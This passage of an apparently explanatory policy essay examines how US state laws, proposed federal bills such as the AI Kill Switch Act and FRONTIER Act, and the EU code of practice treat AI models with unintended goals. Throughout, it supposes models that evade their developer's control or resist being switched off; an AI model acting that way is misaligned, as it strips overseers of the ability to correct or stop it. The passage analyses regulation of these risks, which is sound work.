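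Of the proposals, this one is closest to the weapons treaties because it bans a kind of system, not just careless handling of one. But the definition would need careful drafting. If any one of the abilities were enough, the ban would cover models already on sale, because agents showed the second ability several times in 2026. If all of them were required, a developer could release a system that had all but the last. Because the definition is based on abilities, it would also ban an obedient system that has them and allow a weaker one that pursues goals nobody gave it.

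Representative Ted Lieu's planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down, which an inspector could check more easily. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. That would define a wrong, but one committed by the employee.

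None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. LegiScan lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in committee. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would have overridden much of the three state laws. The new version would override only weaker state laws and would require disclosures and audits on recursive self-improvement. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

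### Whether this amounts to a law of unintended goals

These texts show that the law does address unintended goals. Three American states include a model's evasion of control in the same definition as nerve gas, and the EU code names misalignment. But the evidence mostly supports the narrower claim that no law defines a wrong committed by a system with unintended goals. The state laws punish only what a company does or neglects to do: failing to publish or send a document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or departing from its own framework.

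California's legislators treated unintended goals as seriously as weapons, attaching the same duties to all three clauses. A company that trains a model capable of expert help with anthrax has to assess the risk, publish and report, just as it would for a model that could evade its control. If the AI statute were repealed, someone who used a model to make anthrax would still face life in prison under section 175, and someone who sent an agent to hack a hospital would still be guilty under the CFAA. But if a model evaded its developer's control by itself, no older offence would apply unless somebody could prove that a person had been criminally careless.

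A company's duty to follow its own framework could work as a prohibition in some cases. A company might promise in its framework not to use a model internally until the model had passed a shutdown test. If it then used the model without running the test, the attorney general could seek a penalty even if nothing had gone wrong. But a company can avoid making the promise, or change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

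The EU rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks is harder to avoid and is the best counterexample to the narrow claim. Developers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk but must justify them to the EU's AI Office. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must always assess four risks, including loss of control. For these, the code requires measurable tiers based on what the model can do, while considering its inclinations is optional. So even a rule about loss of control starts from a list of dangerous abilities, as the company thresholds for weapons do, and a capable model with an unintended goal falls into much the same tier as an equally capable model without one.

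There is a good argument for starting with disclosure. Until someone can test reliably for unintended goals, a ban on them would either block all AI systems or have no effect, and incident reports would supply some of the data such a test needs. But the argument depends on getting those reports, and the state laws require them only for death or injury, which excludes most of the minor accidents a regulator could learn from.

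The auditor in Illinois checks whether a developer has met the law's requirements. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, a licensed organisation would also have to judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. If a model might resist being switched off, the organisation would need to estimate how likely this was, and nobody has a trial like Hong's to base that estimate on.
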